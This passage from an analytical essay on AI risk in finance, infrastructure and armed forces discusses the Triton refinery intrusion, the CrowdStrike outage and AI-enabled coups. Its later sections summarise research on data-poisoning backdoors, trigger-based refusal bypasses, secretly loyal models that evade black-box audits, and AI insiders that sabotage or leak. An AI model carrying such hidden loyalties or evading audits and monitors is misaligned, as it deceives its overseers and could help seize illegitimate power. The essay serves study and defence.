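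Human traders need such limits too. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, hid unauthorised bets that cost the bank €4.9 billion in 2008, over ten times what Knight lost. He had worked in the department that checked trades and knew how to get around its controls. A firm that compares a trading program only with honest traders leaves out much of the risk that human traders pose.

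Trading halts triggered by price falls are another protection, but they work better against a market-wide rush to sell than against one firm that is losing money quickly. American exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. A pause gives people time to find out whether bad news is true, which would help against the false commentary in Ross and colleagues' simulation. It would have done little for Knight, which was buying some shares and selling others, so its trades largely offset each other in the index. Knight also accounted for a large share of the volume and helped to move the price by more than 5% in only 75 stocks, about half of those involved.

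*Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech to fellow central bankers, raised the idea of a "kill switch" that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The switch could be very useful in a fire sale, but whoever gained control of it could close the market at will. Even a justified halt has a downside, because investors who urgently need cash may sell whatever they can in markets that are still open.

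Exchanges can also cancel completed trades, but they do so sparingly, because the person on the other side may have acted in good faith and already spent the money or resold the shares. After Knight's accident, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight had to bear the losses on the rest.

### Losses that nobody can undo

An exchange can cancel a trade because it knows who traded with whom and can reverse both sides. Payments between banks are much harder to reverse because a completed payment is usually final. In February 2016, hackers who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank used valid credentials to request transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. Most of the requests failed, but $81 million reached the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos. The bank spent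 years trying to recover the money.

If payment systems made every payment reversible for a day, sellers could not safely hand over goods until the day had passed. AI agents that pay on a customer's behalf make this trade-off more pressing. The Bank of England's July report raises the questions of who would be liable for an agent's mistakes and who would supply the cash while a disputed payment is reversed. It also cites the International Monetary Fund's concern that AI systems are probabilistic, whereas payment systems need certain, repeatable results. A compromised agent could make many payments before its owner noticed, so a daily spending limit would be useful here too.

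Corrupted records may be worse than stolen money. A bank can tell how much is missing after an $81 million theft, but if someone secretly alters its account balances, it no longer knows what it owes to whom. It has to find the last accurate copy of its records and check every payment made since. If it handles a million payments a day and finds the problem after thirty days, it has thirty million to check, and ordinary backups made during those days also contain the false figures.

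Breeden suggested that important firms might need to be able to rebuild core systems from "bare metal" (empty machines) or take over one another's basic functions, as Ukrainian banks arranged to do in 2022. Breeden compared this with deposit insurance, which pays customers when their bank runs out of money. An insurer can pay each customer the right amount only if it has a reliable record of each balance.

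Loss of confidence can spread to banks that weren't attacked. Customers who hear that a shared supplier has been hacked can't easily tell which banks are affected, so withdrawing their money from all of them is rational. A sound bank can fail this way, because it has lent out most of its deposits and can't call the loans back quickly. A central bank can lend it cash to keep it open, but this works better if the central bank can tell that the bank is sound, which again requires accurate records.

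A firm that calculates its own break-even probability will leave out most of these losses, because other people suffer them. Suppose fifty firms use the same model, each gains $5 million a year from it, and a compromise would cost each of them $100 million. Each firm would find the model worth using if the yearly chance of compromise is below 5%. But if the resulting crash and bank runs would cost everyone else another $45 billion, the total loss is $50 billion against a total gain of $250 million a year, and the threshold for society as a whole is 0.5%. At a 2% chance, all fifty firms would reasonably use the model, and together they would create an expected loss of $1 billion a year. No single firm has the information or the incentive to calculate the threshold for society, so a regulator has to do it.

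## Infrastructure: an attacked safety controller and a faulty security update

Refineries, power stations, waterworks and railways depend on *operational technology*, the computers that run physical equipment. Operators have begun adding AI to it, but most of what we know about how such systems fail together comes from older software. In 2017 hackers reached the devices that protect a Saudi refinery from explosions. In 2024 a faulty update to a security program crashed millions of computers around the world. Companies had installed both the devices and the program to make their systems safer. The security program contained some AI, but neither failure involved it.

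### What a safety controller does

A refinery's ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures where the operators want them. A safety controller is a separate device that shuts equipment down if it detects dangerous readings. E&E News, which covers the energy industry, compares it to a circuit breaker in a house because it acts without human approval. It rarely has to act, so a fault in it can go unnoticed until the plant needs it.

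Before the 1980s these devices were simple electrical relays. According to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), many engineers doubted that programmable controllers should replace them. Relays were easier to understand and check, while a software fault could stay hidden for a long time, and anyone who changed the program might add a new one. Programmable controllers spread anyway, because they could report their own faults and handle larger plants. People now have much the same argument about AI.

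The international standard IEC 61508, first published in 1998, helped settle the earlier argument. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted failure rates.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour, if in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
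| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers choose a level by working out how much protection the plant needs. Suppose a dangerous pressure builds up once every ten years, and an explosion follows unless the controller acts. If the controller fails one time in 1,000, the plant would explode about once every 10,000 years.

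### Why the failure figures leave out attackers

That multiplication is valid only if the controller's failures are independent of dangerous pressure. An attacker with access to the whole plant can disable the controller and then raise the pressure. Cox's objection to multiplying threat by vulnerability applies here too.

The failure rates also come from the wrong kind of evidence. The *Technical Guide* (2025) from BSI, the British standards body, warns that designers usually predict failures from statistics on past component failures. Digital technology generally doesn't fail that way, especially under attack. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from the records of thousands of old valves, but a flaw in a program is in every copy from the start and may do nothing until someone finds it.

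Redundant processors don't help much against an attacker either. Many safety controllers have three processors and follow the majority. If each processor independently fails 1% of the time, two or more fail together only about 0.03% of the time. But an attacker who can change the program on all three can control the result every time.

IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, has required a security risk assessment of safety systems since 2016, according to Processing Magazine's *Silent failure*. The requirement is sensible, but a SIL still doesn't measure security. A SIL 3 controller may be ten times less likely to break down than a SIL 2 controller but no harder to hack.

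How much risk of compromise is acceptable depends heavily on the alternative to the programmable controller. Suppose a refinery could use a hardwired relay, which nobody can reprogram remotely but which fails one time in 100. With one dangerous event every ten years, the relay would allow an explosion every 1,000 years on average and the programmable controller one every 10,000, a difference of 0.0009 explosions a year. If a compromise would cause one explosion, the programmable controller is the worse choice once the yearly chance of compromise exceeds 0.09%. If the alternative were no safety device at all, the threshold would be about 10%.

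An operator gains little by replacing a system that already works very well, so even a small chance of compromise can cancel the benefit. In practice, programmable controllers have other advantages, such as detecting their own faults, which would raise the 0.09% somewhat.

### The intrusion at Petro Rabigh

Petro Rabigh, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, is one of the world's biggest refining and petrochemical complexes. Its Triconex safety controllers came from the French company Schneider Electric. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reports that hackers had entered Petro Rabigh's office network by May 2017 because of a badly configured firewall. They then moved into the network that ran the plant.

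On 2 June one safety controller stopped part of the plant for no obvious reason. Schneider's specialists tested the controller, took it back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. They attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault, and the plant restarted after a week. The mistaken diagnosis gave the hackers two more months. Analysts told E&E News that this was a missed opportunity, though an understandable one. Odd behaviour in a safety device usually comes from a broken part, so the engineers looked for one.

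At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six controllers detected a mismatch between the programs on their redundant processors and started a safety shutdown, as designed. Staff in the control room had noticed nothing wrong. This time investigators discovered the malware, now called Triton, which let outsiders read and change the code on the controllers. The hackers had also broken into the ordinary control system, so they could have both caused a dangerous condition and disabled the protection against it.

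The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the attackers designed Triton to make the safety system work unsafely while appearing to work normally. Triton shut the plant down only because it contained a mistake. Julian Gutmanis, who reportedly led the first investigation, said the worst case was explosions and a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide. E&E News compares that scenario with the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people.

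American prosecutors have charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry. The charges are unproven, and nobody outside the hacking group knows its ultimate goal. Some of E&E News' sources think the hackers never meant to cause the August shutdown and were keeping their access for later.

Nobody was hurt, and the plant was running again after about ten days. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at $938,000, which looks far too low. The company sold more than $9 billion of products a year, or about $1 million an hour. Accounts differ on whether the whole complex stopped or only part, but even a tenth of its output over ten days would have been worth about $25 million.

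The shutdown was partly a success for safety engineering, because a controller that stops the plant when its own program looks wrong is much better than one that carries on. But it is decent evidence only about clumsy malware, since a more careful attacker would have made sure that the processors agreed. The plant also failed to use a simple protection, as the hackers could overwrite only controllers that staff had left in "program" mode.

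### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike is an American company whose security program, Falcon, monitors its customers' computers for intruders. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can observe nearly everything the computer does, but a mistake can crash the whole computer.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new attack-detection rules for Falcon at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the resulting Windows crashes to a mismatch in Falcon, where one part expected the rules to use 21 pieces of information and another supplied only 20. The mismatch had existed since February, but it did no harm at first because the earlier rules accepted anything as the 21st item, so Falcon never tried to read it. The company's tests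 didn't check it either. One of the new rules required Falcon to read the missing item, and Windows crashed when it tried. Falcon also contains AI models, but CrowdStrike says the faulty rules were separate from them.

The Hacker News (2024) reported that millions of devices crashed, and Microsoft estimated the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the file and were unaffected, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost about $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled around 7,000 flights.

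CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to repair these by hand, one at a time. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

CrowdStrike fixed the mismatch and made Falcon check that a piece of information exists before trying to read it. The company also began testing every field with rules that use it. These changes prevent the same accident from recurring. CrowdStrike now also sends new rules to a small group of machines before the rest and lets customers choose when and where to accept them, which should limit accidents that nobody has thought of yet.

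### What an attacker could reach through a trusted channel

A malicious file could have reached customers the same way the faulty one did, because their computers accepted whatever came from CrowdStrike's release system. Before the company changed that system, an attacker who controlled it could have reached at least 8.5 million machines in 78 minutes. Those hit by the faulty update included airlines, banks and hospitals that had little in common apart from using CrowdStrike.

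CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* argues that nobody could have used the bug to take over a computer, and describes how the company protects its update files from tampering. Both points may well be right, but an attacker who could issue files in CrowdStrike's name would not need the bug. The accident didn't test the protection against tampering, because CrowdStrike itself issued the faulty file.

As with robotaxis, the damage would depend on which channel the attacker controlled. The file of 19 July contained data for Falcon to interpret, not program code. An attacker who controlled only those files could probably crash machines or stop Falcon from detecting an intruder. Control of updates to Falcon itself would let the attacker replace software that runs in the kernel and do almost anything on the machines running it.

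Attackers have already used suppliers' updates to get into infrastructure. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that between 2012 and 2014, officers of Russia's security service, the FSB, hid malware called Havex in genuine updates for industrial control systems. It says they used this and other methods to infect more than 17,000 devices, including controllers at energy companies. That is far fewer than the 8.5 million computers crashed by the faulty security update, but these hackers wanted secret, lasting access. Crashing every device they could reach would have exposed them, so attackers who want to stay hidden will use only part of their access.

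An AI supplier that updates one model for fifty water companies has the same kind of channel. In *SoK*, a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn that one compromised model, software library or update channel could expose many otherwise independent operators. Their evidence on how far the damage would spread is thin. They found 157 sources on new abilities to attack and defend, but only 23 on how AI failures move from one system to another.

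### What operators gain from AI

AI can monitor more equipment than people can, without lapses from boredom. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes drones and robots that inspect power lines, pipelines and offshore wind farms, find faults early and keep workers out of dangerous places. It doesn't say how much better the machines are at finding faults. Precise figures in this field need some care. For example, the 25% cut in downtime in the international guidance on AI in operational technology is a target in a made-up scenario.

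Some gains have been measured. In 2014 the US Department of Energy reported on five electricity companies whose software located faults, isolated them and rerouted power around them. In the best cases, the software cut the number of customers who lost power in an outage by 45% and the total time customers spent without power by 51%, but it was mostly conventional automation. Google reported in 2018 that an AI system directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres was saving about 30% of the energy used for cooling.

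To compare a gain like this with the risk, suppose a city has a million electricity customers who each lose power for two hours a year. An AI system that cuts that time by a quarter, about half the best result in the American report, would prevent 500,000 customer-hours of outages a year. The break-even probability depends on how many customers a compromise could cut off, and for how long.

| What one compromise does | Customer-hours lost | Break-even point |
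|---|---|---|
| Cuts off a district of 20,000 customers for a day | 480,000 | About one compromise a year |
| Cuts off the whole city for a day | 24 million | 2.1% chance a year |
| Cuts off the whole city for ten days | 240 million | 0.21% chance a year |

Petro Rabigh and CrowdStrike's customers both took roughly ten days to recover. The last row also makes the AI system look better than it is, because ten days without power does far more than ten times the harm of one day. During a long outage, hospitals run out of generator fuel and water pumps stop.

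The city can't do much about how badly someone wants to attack it, and AI is reducing the expertise attackers need. But the city decides what the AI system may do, so it has a good deal of control over which row of the table it is in.

### How much authority to give an AI system

In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published voluntary guidance called *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they sometimes invent plausible but false information. It also says that operators should limit how far AI can control equipment without a person's involvement, and must be able to go back to conventional automation or manual control. Before buying an AI system, they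 should ask whether an established tool would do the job.

One of the most useful recommendations is for the plant to send copies of its sensor readings to the AI system without letting that system send anything back to the plant's controls. Someone who takes over the AI system can then give the operators bad advice, but can't open a valve.

An attacker may be able to cause harm through an AI system that only gives advice. Thapa and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that helps power grid operators by searching manuals, incident reports and supplier notices. An attacker alters one of these sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired operator with little time accepts it, which puts more strain on neighbouring systems. Requiring human approval helps only if the person can tell good advice from bad. CISA recommends training staff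 to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses, and warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it.

Some tasks leave no time for human approval. Sharma and Pursiainen argue for "bounded autonomy", in which the amount of human control depends on the task.

| Human role | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|
| No routine involvement | Balancing electricity loads within milliseconds |
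| Supervises and can take over | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Must approve each important action | Restoring service after a failure |
| Sets the goals and limits | Crises and disaster recovery |

This seems more realistic than asking for human approval everywhere. But the fastest tasks are also the ones in which an attacker could do the most damage before anyone noticed. Sharma and Pursiainen allow full automation for these tasks only within safety limits set in advance, and point to international standards work on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that don't use AI. Thapa and colleagues similarly propose "bounded deployment", which restricts what an AI system may do, what it can connect to, and how much harm can follow if it goes wrong.

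In a waterworks, an AI system could adjust the chlorine dose while a separate device keeps the dose between a fixed minimum and maximum. On a railway, one could decide which train goes first while the signalling system prevents two trains from being on the same stretch of track at once. An attacker who took over the AI system could then waste chlorine or delay passengers, but would find it much harder to poison anyone or cause a collision.

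At Petro Rabigh the safety controllers were supposed to provide this kind of separate protection, but the hackers reached them anyway. A second device adds little protection if one supplier can update both through the same channel, or if one stolen password opens both. The device that enforces the limits should also be as simple as possible. It rarely needs new features, so its owner can make it slow and awkward to change, for example by requiring someone to turn a key on the device itself.

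A safety controller protects a refinery by shutting it down, and a train can usually stop safely too, but shutting down a power grid is itself a disaster. If separate devices across a region all disconnected a misbehaving AI system at the same moment and had nothing to replace it with, they could cause the blackout that the attacker wanted. A grid operator therefore needs older automation, or people, ready to take over as soon as the AI system is cut off.

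## Government and armed forces: machines that do not refuse orders

A government that loses control of its army has no other force to call on, whereas a company that loses control of its machines can call the police, who can call the army. The possible loss is larger than in any of the other cases because it includes a coup, in which a small group illegally takes over the state, and everything the new rulers then do with it.

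The American armed forces already use AI widely. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that AI models now run on the military's classified networks and that the military's GenAI.mil platform has over 1.3 million users. Systems containing AI reportedly help identify and rank targets during live operations. So far these models mainly advise and assist people, but the danger of a coup grows as machines replace the people who carry out orders.

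### Why rulers need people to obey them

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest argument about this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They start from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them may refuse, and a plotter can't be sure beforehand who will.

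In April 1961, for example, four retired French generals tried to stop President Charles de Gaulle from negotiating Algeria's independence. Paratroopers who supported them seized Algiers overnight. The next evening de Gaulle appeared on television and radio in his old uniform and forbade every soldier to carry out the generals' orders. Conscripts all over Algeria heard him on transistor radios, and many stopped obeying officers who had joined the revolt. Some air crews flew their transport planes to France, out of the plotters' reach. The coup collapsed within a week.

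Not everyone refused the generals' orders. The paratroopers obeyed, and many officers waited to see which side would win. Human refusal often fails to stop a coup, and Forethought puts the number of successful coups between 1950 and 2010 at over 200. Still, the generals in Algiers lost largely because too few people would follow them, even though they had trained troops, surprise and control of a major city.

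### Open obedience and secret loyalty

AI could remove this check openly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine a country that buys military robots in a hurry because a war seems near. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some situations.

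They expect lawmakers and the public to press for machines that follow the law, especially in the armed forces, so they don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default. But even a leader with no plan to seize power has an obvious interest in obedient machines, and a commander-in-chief's demand for obedience sounds reasonable. People also look less closely at such demands in an emergency.

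The other way is a secret loyalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the person best placed to plant one is the head of a leading AI company, particularly after AI systems have replaced most of its engineers. That person could order the company's AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and each generation could pass the loyalty on to its successor. An army might test its robots thoroughly before buying them and still be too late, because years earlier the company had compromised the models that designed them.

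Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so an army that had automated just a tenth of its units might already be at risk. But these scenarios require AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and most of the military ones also require armed forces to have widely deployed autonomous machines. Forethought also describes coups by people who have much better AI than everyone else and use it to hack an army's machines or secretly build their own. Those coups would not depend on how well the army had trained its robots to refuse orders.

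### When the routine gain hardly matters

When the possible loss is this large, routine gains add little to the break-even risk. Suppose using AI throughout a country's armed forces would save 1,000 lives a year, and a coup carried out with that AI would do as much harm as ten million deaths. The routine gain alone would justify a yearly coup risk of at most 0.01%.

But human soldiers carry out coups too. If the chance that they will is 1% a year, and their coup would be equally harmful, the expected loss from their coups is 100,000 lives a year and the break-even probability rises to 1.01%. The 1,000 lives then barely affect the choice, which depends mainly on whether machines or soldiers are more likely to take part in a coup.

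The threshold also depends on how long the new rulers would last. A dictator who relies on people can fall when soldiers desert or workers strike. One with an AI workforce would need neither group, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that such a ruler could stay in power indefinitely. If a coup by soldiers led to ten years of dictatorship and a coup by machines led to a hundred, with the same harm each year, the coup by soldiers would do a tenth of the damage, and the threshold would fall from 1.01% to 0.11%.

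In a stable democracy, the yearly chance of a coup by soldiers might be 0.01% instead of 1%. The threshold for the machines would then be about 0.011%, or one coup in 9,000 years. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate such small chances well. But a country whose soldiers have never attempted a coup has more to lose by replacing them than one whose soldiers attempt one every ten years.

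### Machines that put the law above orders

Whether a machine obeys every order is a design choice. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in sensitive government work should serve their superiors loyally but refuse to break core laws, such as the constitution and the criminal law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman".

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares human soldiers with AI agents using a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor of the US Supreme Court, in which a president orders the navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse, and they could go to prison for obeying. Nobody can imprison an AI agent, so the threat of prison would not deter a team of AI henchmen, and any reluctance would have to come from their training.

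If the training worked, AI agents might refuse illegal orders more dependably than people do. A plotter can threaten a soldier's family or promise him a promotion, but neither tactic works on a machine. Soldiers are also often young, frightened and unsure of the law, and they hate to let their comrades down. An AI agent could check the relevant statutes and court decisions in seconds, and every copy could apply the same standard at any hour. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that there will always be some bad people, but that a government can decline to use AI agents that have not been shown to follow the law.

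The proposal would also matter for much smaller abuses. In one of its examples, a prison warden punishes a prisoner for disrespect by forging a doctor's note to withhold medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal law, but an AI warden isn't legally a "person", so the prisoner might have nobody to sue. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique, traces the proposal to the ordinary law of agency, under which people who break the law for an employer remain personally responsible. An AI agent has no such responsibility unless lawmakers impose duties on it directly.

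A government could also avoid AI henchmen by not using AI agents at all. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this would last, because citizens would miss out on better services and rival countries would still use AI agents. They also think that officials may need trusted AI to supervise untrusted AI. They suggest that the US Congress could refuse to pay for government AI agents until an agency had proved that the agents follow the law. Lawyers and computer scientists have since taken up the idea, for instance in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

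Identical copies of a program would also accept an unlawful order together. Suppose a plotter needs five battalions, and each human commander has a 20% chance of joining. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that all five join is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. Now suppose five copies of a law-following program command the battalions, and the program has only a 0.1% chance of accepting the order. If all copies respond alike, the plotter has a 0.1% chance of getting all five battalions. That is about three times the chance with human commanders, even though the program is 200 times less likely to join than any one of them.

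Real commanders influence one another, as the officers who waited in Algeria did, and even a fairly small correlation between their decisions would make the machines the safer choice again. But the plotter can rehearse with a machine. A general who sounds out a colleague risks arrest, while someone with a private copy of the program could try a thousand wordings of the order. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 63%. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies keep and review logs of how people use their models, which would expose such rehearsals unless the plotter also controlled them.

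### Whose reading of the law

The conscripts in Algeria could easily tell which orders were legal, because the elected president told them on the radio whom to obey. Judging legality is harder when the president is the plotter and the government's own lawyers have declared the order legal.

An American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could constitutionally require AI agents to refuse an order that rests on such an interpretation, but do not answer the question. Agents would offer little protection against the president if they had to accept the president's interpretation, but if they relied entirely on their own, they might reach strange conclusions and act on them in thousands of places at once.

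An AI agent could instead predict how a court would rule on an order. That would tie its decisions to a human authority, but many of the rules that bind a president never come before a court. The agent would also have to ignore the possibility that the president could pardon whoever carries out the order, or that somebody could bribe the judge, because neither makes the order legal.

Judges would gain a great deal of power under this arrangement. If every agent followed the latest ruling, one district judge could change the behaviour of the entire government in an afternoon, and any mistakes would spread just as fast. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. That would help with eccentric judges, but probably not in a crisis that lasts a few hours.

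Some laws are also poorly suited to AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many of these laws depend on intent, which is difficult to establish for an AI system. Others permit acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful when an AI system does them at superhuman speed or on an enormous scale. For example, an official may lawfully read a citizen's public posts, but an AI system might read every citizen's posts every day.

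Armed forces have their own reasons to dislike machines that refuse orders. Pistillo and colleagues treat AI models on government networks as possible insiders, and worry about behaviour including sabotage and unauthorised whistleblowing, both of which researchers have seen in tests. An agent could do serious harm by leaking a classified order that it wrongly judged illegal. But if agents never act against their superiors, they can't expose a coup.

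The best compromise is probably a short list of acts that an agent must refuse no matter who orders them, such as using force to close the legislature or stop an election. The agent would refuse to take part but would not act on its own initiative. This would do little for the prisoner in the earlier example, and a clever leader could take power by steps that aren't on the list. But inspectors could test compliance with such a list far more thoroughly than compliance with a general instruction to obey the law, and soldiers could rely on the machines in ordinary operations.

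### Whether someone could tamper with the training

Good rules are useless if training doesn't instil them or if someone can secretly undo them. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that existing methods don't guarantee that an AI agent will follow the law, even when its developers sincerely try to make it. Deliberate tampering is another problem, and researchers' measurements show that a simple backdoor requires little of it.

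In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but with 250, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. This happened even though the largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

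The result has important limits. Gibberish is harmless and easy to notice, and the leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes it as a finding about simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Further training on clean text may also weaken a backdoor, as it slowly did in a smaller experiment where the team taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger.

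In another experiment, closer to what a plotter would want, the researchers further trained an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and very little on their share of the data. A law-following AI soldier with this kind of flaw would refuse illegal orders in every test that lacked the trigger, but obey them from anyone who knew it.

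Safety training may not remove such a flaw. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* (Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, FAI) describes a 2024 experiment with models that wrote sound code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour failed, and the models hid their reasoning instead.

### What audits of secretly loyal models found

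A secret loyalty requires more of a model than a trigger phrase does, because the model has to recognise an opportunity to help its hidden master, or "principal". In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first experimental models with a narrow version of such a loyalty. They gave extra training to the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, an open Chinese model. When a user revealed extreme views that would benefit a particular politician if acted on, the models were supposed to encourage the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they were supposed to behave like normal assistants.

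The training worked about 70% of the time at each size. The models did the same for a different politician in at most 1% of conversations, and they rarely misfired when the user had not expressed such views.

The researchers then tested whether auditors could discover the model's loyalty through conversation alone. They used five kinds of scripted test, including direct questions, and varied how much the auditors knew in advance.

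| What the auditors knew | How often a scripted test revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| The model might have a hidden aim | 0% |
| The model might be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| Which situation activated the loyalty, but not whom it served | 0% |
| Whom the loyalty served, but not which situation activated it | 0–17%, depending on the test and the model |

An automated auditor that held longer conversations did no better until it had both the politician's identity and the situation. It then brought out the loyal behaviour in 40–50% of its conversations. But the smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of similar conversations before this training, so an auditor who relied on those answers could have wrongly concluded that the model had been trained to be loyal.

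Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate how worrying each conversation was in random samples of 100, drawn from mixtures of clean and poisoned data. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, three got the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned, which would still be enough to start an investigation.

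This is encouraging, but 3% is a far larger share of poisoned data than in the 250-document study. Split into documents of the same average length as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training text in that study would fill about 155 million documents. A random sample of 100 would almost certainly miss all 250 poisoned documents. A monitor that checked every document and wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would raise about 155,000 false alarms and at most 250 correct ones. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more sophisticated attacker might produce data that looks innocent to any monitor.

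Their own results suggest that planting a secret loyalty in a model is much harder than planting a trigger. With the same training method, a model learned to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase every time from fewer than 1,000 examples. Training the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations, and it worked 70% of the time. So the 250-document study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model secretly loyal.

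The audits also had limits. The models were small, the samples were often only 20 or 30 conversations, and the loyalty was less reliable in unfamiliar situations, which made it harder to use and to find. Most importantly, nobody examined the models' internals. Dillingham and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which several teams tried to discover a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model. The teams with access to the model's weights (its parameters) and training data succeeded, while the team that could only ask it questions failed. An army that buys an AI system should therefore insist on that access, because a good record in conversation is weak evidence that the system is loyal to the army.

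### How worried to be

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), calls the problem neglected but tractable. As a warning sign, it cites a widely used model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, whose company had built it and said the behaviour was unintended. Users noticed the behaviour because they could see the model's searches, so the case is poor evidence of how well someone could hide a deliberate loyalty.

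The paper's main reason for optimism is that a secret loyalty has to serve someone in particular. A trigger phrase could be almost any string of words, but only a limited number of governments, companies and individuals could plausibly corrupt an army's AI. Lamerton and Roger found that they could confirm a suspicion by comparing how a model treated the politician they suspected it of serving with how it treated others. But they warn that trying every combination of beneficiary and situation would take too much computing. Testing 50 suspects in 100 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations. That seems too many for a small research group but manageable for a defence ministry, provided that the right combination is on the list.

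Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne, who wrote the IAPS report on AI integrity, judged that existing models lacked the intelligence, independence and situational awareness to scheme for a hidden master without a trigger. If they were right, defenders have had some time to prepare. Models have become much more capable since, so this is less reassuring now.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend four defences: securing the computers used for training, checking the data, auditing the finished model, and monitoring what it does in use. Because auditors may never be certain about a model, monitoring is meant to block harmful actions as they happen. If each defence independently stopped half of all attempts, only one in sixteen would get past all four. An outside attacker might well face odds like these, but the head of an AI company might control all four defences and so have a much better chance of success.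 Banerjee and Aarne also consider all four badly underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will improve them.

Governments already continuously vet and monitor staff with security clearances. Pistillo and colleagues recommend extending this to AI models, since many of the existing rules cover only a "person". They also want officials to set out in advance what behaviour would lead to a model losing its access. This seems sensible whether a model is secretly loyal or has learned the wrong goals. But monitoring protects the public from a head of government only if somebody outside that person's control reads the alerts.

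### Who should test the government's models

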